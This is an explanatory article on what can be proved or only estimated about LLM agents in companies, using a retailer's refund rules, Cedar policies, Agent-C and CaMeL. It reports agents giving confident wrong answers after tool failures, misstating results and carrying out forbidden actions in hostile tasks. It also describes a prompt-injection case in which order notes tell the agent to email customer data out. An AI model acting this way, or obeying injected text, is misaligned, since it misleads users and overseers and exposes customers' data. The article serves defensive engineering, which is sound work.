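# Reliability guarantees for LLM agents in companies: what can be proved or checked, and what can only be estimated

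## What a reliability claim about a company's agent asserts

A large language model (LLM) is a program that has learned from text to produce text. An LLM agent consists of such a model and the code that runs it, and works towards a goal by calling other software over several steps. Companies let agents query their databases, apply their rules and change their records. The claim that such an agent is reliable mixes two kinds of properties. Engineers can prove some properties or check them on every run, for example that no refund above a set limit goes out. For others, such as whether the agent understood what a customer wanted, they can only estimate a rate from samples.

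### How an agent changes a record

People still use the word "agent" in different ways. The programmer Simon Willison says an agent "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal". A 2026 notice in the Federal Register, the US government's official journal, describes an agent system as at least one generative model plus "scaffolding software" that equips it with tools. Anthropic's *Building effective agents* distinguishes agents from workflows, in which code written in advance fixes the order of the steps. In an agent, the model picks each step after seeing the result of the last one, so nobody can list every possible path beforehand.

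The model produces text and doesn't access databases directly. Some of that text is a tool call, a structured request that names a tool and fills in its parameters. Temporal's *Basic Agentic Loop with Claude and Tool Calling*, a worked example from a maker of workflow software, shows how the surrounding code executes each call and returns the result to the model, until the model answers without requesting a tool. A refund therefore happens when ordinary code acts on the tool call, not when the model writes "I have refunded you."

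Take a retailer whose service agent can look up customers, query orders, issue refunds and send email. Three business rules apply, that is, requirements the company has written down in ordinary language:

1. The agent must verify a customer's identity before it reads or changes anything on the account.
2. It may not refund more than $200 without a staff member's approval.
3. The refunds on an order may never add up to more than the order's price.

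A customer asks for a refund because the coffee machine she bought for $260 leaks. In a good run (one attempt at one task, with all its steps), the agent verifies her identity, finds the order, obtains approval, calls the refund tool with the order number and the amount, and emails a confirmation. In a worse run, it refunds $150 as a goodwill gesture and, when she writes again, another $150. Each payment complies with rule 2, but the $300 total breaks rule 3, which is an invariant, a condition on the records that must hold after every step. If *p* is the price and *r*₁, …, *r*ₙ are the refunds so far, rule 3 requires that *r*₁ + … + *r*ₙ ≤ *p*. Payments of $150 and $110 would satisfy both rules as written, although nobody approved a $260 refund. Before a machine can check rule 2, the company has to decide whether "a refund" means one payment or the total paid for an order.

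The same request can produce either run. A model normally draws each piece of its text at random from a set of likely continuations, and one different choice early on changes the tool results that come back and everything that follows. Outcomes can vary even when the randomness is turned down. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) ran each task five times with the sampling temperature at zero wherever the provider allowed it. Outcomes still differed between runs for all 15 models, partly because of the computing hardware. The agents chose similar types of action each time but varied the order. The order can matter for the retailer, because an agent that reads an account before verifying it breaks rule 1, even though it takes the same two actions as an agent that obeys the rule.

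### Five claims in one

Zhang (2026), in *Reliable Agentic Data Systems*, breaks an agent's answer or action into "obligations" that can fail independently of one another. Fitted to the retailer, they give five claims:

- The agent understood the request. A customer's "last order" may be the last one she placed or the last one that arrived.
- It queried the right data, meaning current records, the right customer, and every earlier refund on the order.
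- It reported the result faithfully. In Zhang's own example a database returns the first 100 rows of 343, and an agent that reports a count of 100 has misstated a correct result.
- It broke no rule.
- It finished the task, so that the right sum went out and the customer heard about it.

Two of the nine entries on Zhang's list are that a saved answer stays valid when the data change and that the agent does not revise a correct figure just because someone asks "are you sure?".

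The claims differ in what can establish them. Whether a result is complete is determined inside the database, and if the database doesn't report it, no model can reconstruct it, however capable. Understanding concerns whether a formal operation matches an informal need, and Zhang argues that no mechanism inside the data system can establish that. For example, a query can run without error and still retrieve the wrong order.

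### Failures that raise no error

The five claims are worth separating because many of their failures look like success. A silent failure is a wrong result or record that raises no error. *Reason Less, Verify More* (Reddy, Challaram and Basu, 2026) studied an agent in a simulated airline whose tools carry out any well-formed request, including those that the airline's written policy forbids. With GPT-4o mini, a cheap older model, 78% of the observed failures left the database wrong without any tool error. Whether such a mistake raises an error depends on the tool's design. If a cancellation tool checks that an order is still pending, a forbidden cancellation returns an error and changes nothing. If it checks only that the order exists, the cancellation goes through and the transcript shows no error.

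Reading data, like writing it, can fail without an error message. In *SilentProbe*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) sent four nearly identical searches to a commercial database of people. With the seniority "vp" and the company size "51,200", the search returned 28,417 records. With "vice_president" it returned none, because the vendor's vocabulary lacks that term. With the size written as "51-200" it returned 160,884, exactly as many as with no size filter, because the server had dropped the filter. All four calls reported success. Li and colleagues also had twelve models work with such interfaces. The models noticed the silent failure in 12% of cases and never repaired it, and in 41% they told the user that nothing existed. Most of the team work for Monid, the company whose service carried the calls, though they have published every call's identifier for others to check. A retailer's agent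 could fail in the same way if it searched for earlier refunds with the status "refunded" when the database uses "settled". The search would return nothing, and the agent would conclude that it may refund the full price again.

This case fits the definition of a silent failure in *Silent Failures in Agent-Tool Interaction* (2026) well: a call appears to succeed but returns insufficient information for the task, and nobody downstream learns of the limitation.

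How often an agent states a wrong result as fact after a tool fails depends heavily on what the tool returned. Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026), in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, injected faults into 2,100 runs of four agents. Depending on the agent, between 6% and 26% of runs ended in a confident wrong answer. Truncated but plausible data led to such answers in 38% of runs, and a denial of permission did so in 15%. In one case, an agent received only half of the rows and reported their sum, $32,000, as total revenue, when the true figure was $48,750. All four models trail today's best, so the rates may well be lower now. But even the agent with the fewest confident wrong answers overall gave them in 27% of its runs with truncated data, which comes with no error message to react to.

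Ordinary software testing may not catch these failures either. Wu (2026), in *When Errors Become Narratives*, followed one personal-assistant system with 4,286 unit tests and 827 governance checks. People looking at the output caught roughly 70% of its silent failures, while the tests kept passing through most incidents. This is one researcher's account of one system, and the share could be quite different in a company's service desk.

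### Five ways to back a claim

If neither the transcript nor the absence of errors is evidence of success, a claim needs some other backing. Zhang distinguishes five kinds.

- By construction: the failure cannot be expressed. If the refund tool accepts no amount above $200, and larger refunds go through a separate tool that only staff can use, no output of the model can break rule 2.
- Verified: a deterministic check establishes the property. Before each refund, a gate (software outside the agent's decision loop that allows or blocks a proposed tool call) adds the new amount to the earlier refunds and compares the sum with the price.
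- Statistical: the property holds with a stated probability, under stated assumptions about which requests arrive and with a named source for the correct answers.
- Monitored: the company detects violations afterwards, at a measured rate.
- Human: a person takes responsibility for the judgement, as with the approval in rule 2.

Applied to the retailer, they give the following picture.

| Claim | By construction | Verified | Statistical | Monitored | Human |
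|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Understood the request | Not available | Not available | Share of sampled requests that reviewers judge understood | Complaints and reopened cases | Customer confirms the agent's reading first |
| Queried the right data | Query tool reaches only the verified customer's orders | Check that every matching row came back | Share of sampled queries that agree with an analyst's | Regular comparison with the ledger | Analyst reads the query |
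| Reported it faithfully | Code copies the figures from the result into the email | Check of each stated figure against the result | Share of sampled emails without an unsupported statement | Audit of sent emails | Staff read the email before it goes |
| Broke no rule | Refund tool accepts nothing above $200 | Gate adds up earlier refunds | Needed for vague rules, such as "be courteous" | Nightly search for over-refunded orders | Staff approve large refunds |
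| Finished the task | Not available | Check that a refund and an email exist, though perhaps the wrong ones | Success rate over sampled runs | Count of cases still open | Customer confirms |

Every claim except understanding and finishing has a full answer in the first two columns. Finishing depends on understanding, because a program can confirm that a refund exists, but whether it was the right refund depends on what the customer wanted. The answers in the human column can also be wrong, since, as Zhang notes, analysts overlook plausible-looking errors in AI-assisted work.

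Even the strong columns hold only if certain trusted components work correctly. *PRIME* (2026) describes a system that releases an agent's conclusions only after recorded checks. It states a theorem that holds for any model, prompt or agent behaviour, but the theorem assumes that the runtime records the checks faithfully and that the output component expresses only authorized conclusions. The retailer's gate also depends on trusted components. Two runs on one order, seconds apart, could each read a refunded total of zero and pass, unless the database locks the order while the gate decides. Someone must also choose in advance what happens if the gate crashes. Reddy and colleagues let the original call proceed to avoid blocking legitimate work, so their guarantee against forbidden writes lapses whenever a gate malfunctions.

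### One answer, or many requests

Guarantees by construction and verification checks support claims about a single output, such as that this refund did not exceed the price, while statistical evidence supports claims about a population of requests. Zhang regards mixing the two as a common source of overclaiming. A claim about one output can be mistaken for a claim about the population, and vice versa.

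If reviewers find that the agent decides 98% of refund requests correctly, that figure is an average across different kinds of requests. The agent might get a third of the requests involving two similar orders wrong and almost every simple one right, so the customer with the leaking coffee machine may not have a 98% chance of correct treatment. A gate's record of blocking every excessive refund for a year can't be used to estimate how often the agent refunds the right order.

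A bound on an agent's error rate over all requests may not hold for the requests selected for it to handle. Suppose the agent would decide at most 2% of all requests wrongly, and the retailer lets it act on the 40% that look easiest while staff take the rest. All of the wrong decisions could still fall within that 40%, giving an error rate of 2/40, or 5%, on the requests the agent handles. In general, if α bounds the error rate over all requests, then Pr[error | released] ≤ α / Pr[released], which is a weak bound when the agent releases few answers. A company that wants an error rate for the decisions its agent actually makes has to estimate it on those decisions.

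For the same reason, Zhang would not summarize reliability in one number. He proposes coverage (the share of requests that get an answer), a certified rate for each claim (the share of answers with valid backing for it), and the share of answers that present an unsupported claim as if it had backing. An agent that refuses every request never presents an unsupported claim as backed, but its coverage is zero. An agent that answers every request and marks each answer "unchecked" also avoids such claims and has full coverage, so the problem appears only in its certified rate, which is zero.

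### What must never happen and what must be reached

The retailer's three rules all forbid something, while its purpose is that customers get their money. Computer science has long treated these as different kinds of requirement. Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*, model an execution as an infinite sequence of states and a property *P* as a set of such sequences. A safety property says that some "bad thing" never happens, a liveness property that some "good thing" eventually does. With *σ*ᵢ for the first *i* states of an execution *σ*, *α* for any finite beginning and *β* for any infinite continuation:

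- *P* is a safety property if, whenever *σ* is not in *P*, there is an *i* such that *σ*ᵢ*β* is not in *P* for any *β*.
- *P* is a liveness property if every *α* has some *β* for which *αβ* is in *P*.

Rule 2 is a safety property because once an unapproved $250 refund has gone out, no later step can change the fact that the rule was broken, and the violation can be traced to a particular step. "The customer eventually gets her refund" is a liveness property because it could still come true after any number of steps without a refund. Alpern and Schneider proved that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. For example, "Pay her what she is owed, and read nothing before verifying her" combines a liveness property about payment with a safety property about verification.

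The distinction matters for a gate, which checks one proposed step given the run so far and can refuse it. Refusing steps is enough to prevent a bad outcome, but it cannot produce a good one. Real agents have step limits, and "finish within 20 steps" is formally a safety property because any failure is evident by step 20, but a gate still cannot complete the task by blocking calls.

A gate also cannot enforce every prohibition. *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited*, by Basin, Jugé and colleagues, distinguishes actions that an enforcement mechanism can prevent from those it can only observe. If a shop assistant can refund the same order at the till, a gate on the agent's tools cannot prevent that refund and can at best record it afterwards. The gate then keeps the agent from breaking Rule 3 but does not guarantee that the rule holds for the order.

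An agent that does nothing keeps all three rules. The main measure in *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 38 studies, is therefore the share of tasks that end in safe success, meaning that the agent completes the task correctly without violating the safety property on the way. A gate may be able to guarantee the safety property, but correct completion can only be estimated from a sample, so the whole measure is an estimate.

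### Proof, test, estimate

A proof covers every run that its assumptions admit, including runs nobody has seen. *Methods for Formal Verification of Agent Skills* (2026) treats the model as an adversary that may emit any call, so the argument requires no knowledge of how the model works, but it leaves the model itself unverified. A test covers only the runs that someone tried. One excessive refund in testing refutes the claim that none can occur, but a thousand clean runs do not prove it. If the tested runs were a fair sample, they can support an estimate for similar runs, with some margin of error. The same paper argues that neither a soundness proof nor an adversarial test can replace the other. This seems right for the retailer, because the proof may rest on a mistaken picture of the refund system, and staff would find the mistake by trying to break the real system.

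Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, require any reliability claim to define failure, state the operating conditions it covers, and provide documented evidence, which stays valid only while those conditions remain materially unchanged. "Our agent is 97% reliable" does none of this. A usable version might be "On refund requests in English that concern one order, with the present model, prompt and tools, reviewers judged that 970 of 1,000 randomly drawn runs paid the right amount and broke none of the three rules." The company could also make a separate claim, without a percentage, that the agent's refund tool cannot pay out more than $200 without approval.

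## Proofs about permissions and data flow around the model

The retailer can state that its refund tool never pays out more than $200 without approval, even though nobody can predict what the model will write next. *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows*, from Amazon Web Services, recommends treating the model as an untrusted actor because it may request a harmful tool call by mistake or because of a prompt injection (instructions that an attacker hides in text the agent reads). The proof then covers only the software between the model and the company's records. That software is far simpler than a model and gives the same answer to the same input.

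Brooker (2026) argues in *Agent Safety is a Box* that careful prompting and training help an agent finish its work, but only a deterministic layer outside the agent can guarantee that it won't take a given action. Brooker works for AWS, which sells such a layer, but the argument doesn't depend on who builds it.

### How Cedar decides

AWS developed Cedar, an open-source language for rules about who may do what. A Cedar policy covers a principal (who is asking), an action, a resource (what the action affects) and any further conditions. Slightly simplified, the $200 limit looks like this:

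```
permit (principal, action == Action::"IssueRefund", resource)
when { context.input.amount <= 200 };
```

Each policy either permits or forbids requests. The authorizer, the program that answers requests, allows a request if at least one permit policy matches it and no forbid policy does. Otherwise it denies the request. So if the retailer gives its agent a new tool for changing delivery addresses and forgets to write a policy for it, the agent can't use the tool. And if the security team forbids refunds to gift cards, that rule holds even if other teams add permit policies later.

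*Cedar* (Cutler, Disselkoen and colleagues, 2024) explains why its policy language leaves out features that programmers usually expect. The language has no general loops, so a decision always finishes. Policies have no side effects, so the order in which the authorizer reads them doesn't affect the decision.

AWS has machine-checked proofs of these properties for Cedar, the best-documented gate available, but they are proofs about a model of the authorizer. Disselkoen, Eline and colleagues (2024), in *How We Built Cedar*, wrote the model in about 1,700 lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. They proved that a request without a matching permit policy is denied, that forbid overrides permit, that the order of policies doesn't matter and that evaluation always ends. Customers run a separate program of about 15,700 lines of Rust, which the team has tested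 very thoroughly but not proved correct. The team sends millions of random policies and requests to both programs and compares the answers. These comparisons and other random tests of the Rust code exposed 21 bugs. The work on the proofs exposed four more, including a case where Cedar's policy checker would never have finished, which ordinary tests would have had trouble finding.

Cedar ignores any policy that raises an error. This is cautious for a permit policy, because the request loses a reason to pass, but ignoring a forbid policy can allow a request that should have been blocked. For example, if someone tries to forbid refunds on orders marked `flagged` but types `flaged`, the policy raises an error each time and never blocks anything. Cedar's validator catches such mistakes by comparing policies with a description of the company's data. Disselkoen and colleagues proved that a policy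 that passes the validator never causes this kind of error, provided the requests also match the description.

### Whether any request could get through

A company with hundreds of policies may want to know whether some odd combination lets a large refund pass. Testing can't settle this, since there are far too many possible requests. Cedar's designers instead made it possible to translate a set of policies into logical formulas for an SMT solver, a program that searches for values that make a formula true or establishes that there are none. For the refund limit the formula is

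Allow(*q*) ∧ action(*q*) = IssueRefund ∧ amount(*q*) > 200.

If the solver finds a request *q* that fits, the retailer has an example of the gap. If it reports that the formula is unsatisfiable, no such request exists. Cutler and colleagues designed the translation to be sound (when the solver reports that no request fits, none does), complete (any request it finds is a real example) and decidable (the solver can always reach an answer). In their experiments, translating and solving took 75 milliseconds on average.

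The same method compares an old set of policies with a new one by searching for a request that only one of them allows. In an example from AWS, a shop allows bulk discounts on orders of 50 items or more, unless the order contains limited-edition products. Someone then changes the exception so that it applies only if the quantity also exceeds 200. A human reviewer could easily mistake the added condition for a stricter policy, but it narrows the exception, so an order for 73 limited-edition items now gets a discount it was previously denied. The analysis reports the new set as more permissive. It also detects policies that can never allow anything, such as one that requires a customer to be in the "Gold" and "Platinum" tiers at once.

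*SymCert* (Torlak, 2026) points out that the translation is also software, and that a subtle mistake in it can silently make the analysis wrong. The paper therefore provides a translator with its own proof in Lean.

### From a policy to each tool call

AgentCore Policy, which became generally available on March 3, 2026, applies Cedar to agents (AWS, *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available*, 2026). Network controls let the agent send traffic only to a gateway. When the model requests a tool, the gateway treats the call as a Cedar request, with the tool as the action and the call's arguments as the context, and then forwards or denies it. The gateway also gives the agent a list of tools that omits any the policies would always deny, so the model normally doesn't try them.

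Some parts of such a request are more trustworthy than others. The caller's identity comes from a login token, which the model can't alter, but the model supplies the amount and the order number. Suppose the refund tool also had a parameter called `approved`, and a policy permitted refunds above $200 only when it was true. The solver would confirm that no such refund can pass without approval, but the model could still get any refund through by setting `approved` to true. Rule 2 is therefore effective only if the approval comes from a record that staff can write to and the agent can't.

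### Why rule 3 needs a running total

An agent can refund $450 on a $200 order without breaking the policy. If it makes three refund requests of $150 each, every request is within the per-call limit, and Cedar returns the same decision for the same request however often it arrives.

To prevent this, the gate has to know what the retailer has already refunded. An application that calls Cedar directly can supply the figure along with the order:

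```
when { resource.refunded + context.input.amount <= resource.price }
```

This is still plain Cedar, so the solver can still analyse it. The retailer's own code has to keep `refunded` correct.

AgentCore offers another option, Dogwood, an extension of Cedar that AWS released in August 2026. Its conditions can refer to the agent's earlier tool calls, for example to the number of calls or the total of the amounts in them. InfoQ's *AWS Open-Sources Dogwood, Extending Cedar to Govern Sequences of Agent Tool Calls* (2026), an article on a news site for software developers, explains that Cedar's analysis tools don't work on conditions about history. A company that uses such conditions therefore can't use the solver to check all possible requests, which is why AWS made Dogwood a separate language.

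In AgentCore, Dogwood's totals also cover at most the last 24 hours of the current session, according to AWS's *Temporal policies*. The caller supplies the session's identifier, and AWS's *Authoring temporal policies* warns that a caller can reset a limit by starting a new session. If a customer wrote again a week later, the total would start from zero. Dogwood can therefore keep an agent within a budget during one conversation, but rule 3 applies for the life of an order, so enforcing it requires a total from the retailer's ledger.

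### The proof for any number of steps

With such a total, the retailer can prove that rule 3 holds after every step. Let *p* be the order's price and *R*ₖ the total refunded after the agent has taken *k* steps. The gate passes a refund of *r* only if *R*ₖ + *r* ≤ *p*. The claim is that *R*ₙ ≤ *p* for every *n*.

At the start nothing has gone out, so *R*₀ = 0 ≤ *p*. Suppose *R*ₖ ≤ *p* after some step *k*, and consider whatever the model does next.

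- If it doesn't request a refund on this order, or the gate blocks the request, the total stays the same and *R*ₖ₊₁ = *R*ₖ ≤ *p*.
- If the gate passes a refund of *r*, then *R*ₖ₊₁ = *R*ₖ + *r*, which is at most *p* because the gate has just checked exactly that.

In both cases the invariant still holds after the step, so by induction it holds after any number of steps. On the $200 order, the first $150 is paid out, and the gate blocks the second request because it would bring the total to $300.

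The same argument works for any invariant *I* on the company's records if *I* holds at the start and every action that the gate allows preserves *I*. For a rule in plain Cedar, the solver can prove the second condition for all requests at once.

The proof doesn't depend on the model, so it stays valid if the company changes models or an attacker takes control of the agent's text. It also holds for a run of a thousand steps as well as a run of three, while a success rate rarely does. The retailer gets a limit on its losses, as Brooker says of a similar refund rule, but the limit may be high. With 10,000 refundable orders at an average of $80, an agent that goes wrong could still pay out $800,000 without violating rule 3.

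The proof also depends on four assumptions.

**The proof assumes that every change goes through AgentCore's gateway.** AgentCore checks only that traffic, so the proof doesn't cover a refund made at the till. Brooker adds that the tools must not have exploitable side effects. For example, a general tool for running database commands would let the agent edit the ledger without requesting a refund. The invariant also includes the order's price, so if another tool lowers that price after a refund, the total refunded can exceed it even though no more money has moved.

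**The state that the gate reads is accurate.** If refunds take a minute to reach the gate's copy of the ledger, the gate adds the new amount to a total that is too low. For rules about history, the gate reads the log of past calls instead of the ledger. InfoQ reports that AWS expects anyone who runs Dogwood themselves to provide authenticated events, trusted timestamps and durable storage, among other things.

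**Check and execution are atomic,** so nothing else can change the records between them. In the proof, the gate tests the refund against *R*ₖ and the payment is added to the same *R*ₖ. With parallel calls these can be different numbers. InfoQ retells an AWS example in which an agent sends three transfers of $2,000 at once under a cap of $5,000. If the policy counts only completed transfers, the total is still zero at each check and all three pass. If it counts requests, the third fails the check. Counting requests is safer, but a refund that passes the gate and then fails at the bank would presumably still count, so the customer's second attempt might be blocked.

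A proof about permissions assumes that the rule is right. AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies* gives the requirement as "$500 or less", but the policy below it tests for an amount under 500, so the gate would refuse a refund of exactly $500.

Zhang proposes attaching to each such claim a certificate that lists the property, the kind of guarantee, the trusted components and the assumptions. For rule 3, the trusted components would be the gateway, the authorizer, the refund tool and the database with its locks, but not the model.

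### Rules about the order of steps

Rule 1 requires the agent to verify a customer before it reads her account. A gate can enforce this if it keeps a record of the run. Kamath, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, built a system for such rules, called Agent-C. Their rule for a retail agent says, in effect:

for every time *t* at which the agent reads order *o*, there is an earlier time *t*′ < *t* at which it looked up a user by email, the lookup succeeded, and the user it returned owns *o*.

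The ownership condition is easy to forget. If the rule required only an earlier identity check, a customer could verify her own identity and then have the agent read a stranger's order.

Agent-C keeps a trace, a list of all calls so far with their inputs and outputs. When the model proposes a call, Agent-C adds it to the trace and uses a solver to check whether any continuation of the run could still satisfy all the rules. If one could, the call goes ahead. Otherwise the model has to try again. Agent-C checks continuations because a rule like "after opening a file, close it" is always violated between the opening and the closing. If the solver does not confirm within two minutes that a valid continuation exists, Agent-C discards the call.

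The proof is again by induction, with the trace in place of the refunded total. If the trace complies and Agent-C returns a call, the trace with that call added also complies, so every run that ends normally complies throughout. The theorem about whole runs doesn't cover runs that end in an error state because a required later step never happened. Agent-C can detect that the file is still open, but it can't make the agent close it. Kamath and colleagues also assume that no other process changes the records behind the tools, which few retailers could guarantee.

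The researchers tested Agent-C on τ-bench, a benchmark that simulates customer service at a shop (115 tasks) and an airline (50 tasks). They added 17 hostile tasks for each, in which the user wants something that the policy forbids. Without Agent-C, Claude Sonnet 4.5, a leading model of 2025, followed the shop's rules in 93% of the ordinary tasks when they were in its instructions. It followed them in only 4 of the 17 hostile tasks and carried out the whole harmful action in 5. With Agent-C, it broke no rules in either set. At the airline, Agent-C raised the share of ordinary tasks without a violation from 70% to 100%. GPT-5 and three smaller open models also reached 100% in every set of tasks with Agent-C.

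The theorem predicts a perfect score, so this experiment mainly tests the code. It provides less evidence about whether the formal rules capture the written ones. For example, some of the policies require the customer's explicit confirmation before a change. To make this checkable, Kamath and colleagues added a tool that records the confirmation in the trace. The proof can then establish that the tool was called before the change, but one must still assume that the customer actually agreed.

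The theorem doesn't cover how many tasks the agent will complete. With Agent-C, Sonnet 4.5 completed 80% of the shop's ordinary tasks and 44% of the airline's while obeying the rules, slightly more than it did without Agent-C.

Rules about earlier steps can also restrict the values an agent uses. AWS shows a Dogwood policy that allows a transfer only to an account that a lookup returned earlier in the session, so the model can't send money to an account number it made up. The policy doesn't check who put the number in the data that the lookup returned.

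### Limiting what injected text can cause

Suppose someone writes an instruction in an order's notes telling the agent to email the customer's address and phone number to an outside account. The agent reads the notes while handling an ordinary refund. It has verified the customer and is allowed to send emails, and the refund limits don't apply to emails, so every gate described so far could let the email through.

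Information-flow control deals with this by tracking where data came from and where they may go. Debenedetti and colleagues (2025), in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*, apply it to agents in a system called CaMeL, which divides the work as follows:

1. One model reads the user's request and writes a short program containing the tool calls to make. It never sees the contents of the data that the tools return.
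2. A second model reads the untrusted text and extracts values from it, such as an order number. It can't call tools.
3. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. It labels every value with its source and its permitted readers, and passes the labels on to anything computed from that value. Before each tool call it checks the labels against a policy.

The program depends only on the trusted request. Injected text can change the values that pass through the program, and perhaps which branches run, but it can't add a call to the program. If the refund program contains only one email call, which emails the customer, text in the notes can't add a second.

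An attacker might still corrupt the data that the program uses. If the program takes the customer's email address from a field that an attacker can edit, the confirmation goes to the attacker. The labels mark that address as coming from an untrusted source, so a policy can block personal data from being sent there. Somebody has to write that policy, and the guarantee covers only the data flows that the policy restricts.

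CaMeL also assumes that the user is trustworthy, which suits a personal assistant better than a service desk. The retailer's user is a customer, who may be the attacker. If she asks for a refund on her neighbour's order, a program that faithfully follows her request will include that refund, so the retailer would still need its three rules at the gate.

The separation prevents some tasks from being completed. On AgentDojo, a benchmark of tool-using tasks with planted injections, CaMeL solved 77% of the tasks with its guarantee in force, compared with 84% for an undefended system. Part of this loss is hard to avoid, because a request like "do whatever the attached list says" can't be planned without reading the list, and CaMeL doesn't let the planning model read it.

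Later designs extend or relax the separation. *SPA* (2026) deals with agents that save notes or files between requests, so an injection can remain in a saved note until a later request uses it. SPA keeps the labels attached to saved data and doesn't show the contents to the planning model again. Like CaMeL, it needs a complete plan before any tool runs.

*Twin Agent* (2026) gives up some of this strictness. One agent reads the tools' output and passes short hints to another, which is the only one that can take privileged actions. The hints let the acting agent respond to what the data contain, but they can also carry injected text, so a detector screens each one. *Twin Agent* calls this approach secure by design. I would not count it among the proofs, because it assumes that a short text that both evades the detector and misleads the acting agent is hard to find. How hard it is has to be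 measured, and may change with the attackers.

### A permitted action can still be wrong

Suppose the customer with the leaking coffee machine also bought a grinder for $180, and the agent refunds the grinder. The agent verified her identity first, the amount is below $200 and doesn't exceed the grinder's price, and no injected text influenced the call. Every proof holds, even though the agent refunded the wrong item. The proofs would also hold if the agent had paid her only $20.

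Tighter rules can let the gate check part of this. The retailer could ask customers to pick the order on a form, and the gate could compare the agent's order number with that choice. The gate still can't check whether the customer picked the right order, or whether a leak after fourteen months is the kind of defect the company meant to pay for. Zhang would treat an agent's answer as uncertified on this point by default, until a person or a clarifying question settles it. He calls the set of properties a system can guarantee its "guarantee envelope" and describes everything outside it as "measured, not guaranteed".

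## Turning written business rules into rules a machine can check

A proof about a gate starts from a formal rule, which somebody has to write. Suppose the retailer's returns policy contains the sentence "Sale items are non-refundable unless defective." Turning that sentence into a rule a gate can enforce takes four steps.

1. Extract the rule. A person or a model goes through the document, separates requirements from explanations and works out which sentences belong together. The exception for defects might come two pages after the ban. Documents can also be outdated or contradict each other, as some do in BizAgentBench, a benchmark of simulated businesses.
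2. Map its terms to tool arguments and database fields. The refund tool takes an order number and an amount, so the gate has to look up whether the order was a "sale item". A field called `onSale` might describe today's price, while the policy presumably means the price on the day of purchase. For "defective" there may be no field at all.
3. Write the formal rule. In Cedar it could be:

```
forbid (principal, action == Action::"IssueRefund", resource)
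when { resource.soldOnSale && !resource.defectRecorded };
```

4. Check the result, first with software and then against what the company meant.

Mistakes in the second step are hard to find later. *AUTOCEDAR* (Vatsa, Shome and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a web app where a musician shares her new album and band members may download any track. If the translator gives each user a role and tests for the role "band member", members of any band can download the album. The intended rule tests whether the user belongs to the band that made it. Both versions are valid Cedar and read well, and no later check can detect the error in the first, because every later check uses the same vocabulary.

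A formal rule that is too weak allows violations, and one that is too strong blocks legitimate work. *Safe Autoformalization* (Acar and Goldweber, 2026) calls a rule safe to enforce if it allows only actions that the company intends to allow. If *F* is the set of actions the formal rule allows and *I* is the set the company intends to allow, the condition is *F* ⊆ *I*.

### What software can check about a formal rule

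*NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) gives the most detailed count of faulty translations. Its compiler uses a language model to extract rules from a written policy, then ordinary code to check each rule before a gate enforces it. Yu, Kim and Choi applied it to the airline and retail policies of τ²-bench, a later version of the customer-service benchmark τ-bench.

One retail clause requires the agent to authenticate the user at the start of the conversation. The model turned it into a rule that blocked every tool until the user was authenticated, including the two tools that perform the authentication, so no conversation could have got past the first step. Other candidate rules depended on an argument the tool doesn't have, or required the customer's confirmation before the agent could look up a flight. In all, 29 of the 79 candidate rules for the airline and 7 of the 53 for the shop had structural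 defects of this kind.

Yu and colleagues also tested what would happen without the checks, using a second, frozen pool of candidate rules. With the checks off, 8 of the 14 airline rules and 3 of the 5 retail rules that came out could never have worked. With all checks on, every rule could work. The model that extracted the rules was fairly small, with 26 billion parameters, but a frontier model made some of the same mistakes, including a rule that would have blocked all 14 airline tools.

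These checks need only the rule, the tool descriptions and two short tables that a person prepares. Each check covers one rule, so two rules that both pass can still block each other. Cedar's analysis tools can check a whole set of policies for contradictions and rules that never apply.

Structural checks don't compare a rule with the sentence it came from. A telecom policy in the same benchmark requires the agent to check that a bill is overdue before it sends a payment request. The compiler instead produced a rule that bans payment requests while a bill is overdue, which is the only time the agent should send one. The inverted rule passed every structural check. Yu and colleagues caught the error by replaying the rules over recorded runs of an agent without a gate. The inverted rule would have refused 47 of the 49 payment requests in successful runs.

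Such a replay can expose a rule that blocks too much, but not one that blocks too little. In another test, the policy allowed a calendar event only if the user had requested its title and participants. The compiled rule required only that the user had asked for some change. The user's request to send an email met that condition, so the rule allowed an event that an attacker had planted.

A machine also can't check a rule that the translator leaves out. The compiler found candidate rules in 6 of the 8 sections of the airline policy and 8 of the 12 sections of the retail policy. In the retail experiment, the gate let through 582 changes to the records. Of these, 40 broke the policy, including 21 that fell under two clauses with no compiled rule. Yu and colleagues counted the violations with a separate set of hand-written rules, which at first implemented the same two clauses incompletely. An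 audit found the gap, and correcting it raised the measured violation rate under the gate from 3.3% to 6.9%.

### How often the translation is right

To measure accuracy, researchers need a correct version of each rule to compare the translation with. The most prominent figure in the survey by Dantas and colleagues comes from Planetarium, a benchmark in which models translate English descriptions of planning problems into PDDL, a formal planning language. GPT-4o wrote valid PDDL in 96.1% of cases, but only 24.8% of its translations were equivalent to the correct one. The best model given extra training for the task reached 34.2%.

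These figures are poor estimates for a retailer today because they come from GPT-4o, a 2024 model, and from planning problems rather than refund policies. The gap between valid syntax and correct meaning is the more useful finding, because a company that tests only whether its rules compile would see only the 96% for valid syntax.

The survey covers work from 2022 to 2026 on specifying, verifying and enforcing what LLM agents may do. Dantas and colleagues searched six databases in May 2026, and a single reviewer selected the 38 studies they included. Three of the authors repeated the search in September. It returned 37 records, only 13 of which were among the original 38, and all three judged that 11 further records belonged in the survey. Dantas and colleagues give seven of their nine main claims the lowest grade for certainty of evidence, because each rests on one or two studies in narrow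 settings.

In a more recent test, Vatsa and colleagues evaluated AutoCedar on access rules, which are much closer to what a gate enforces. They assembled 200 cases from 43 fields. For each case, a conventional program produced the correct Cedar policy from a structured description, and a language model rewrote the description as ordinary prose. A solver then compared each policy generated from the prose with the correct one over all possible requests. GPT-6-Luna got 132 of the 200 policies right (66%) when asked for them directly, and 178 (89%) with AutoCedar.

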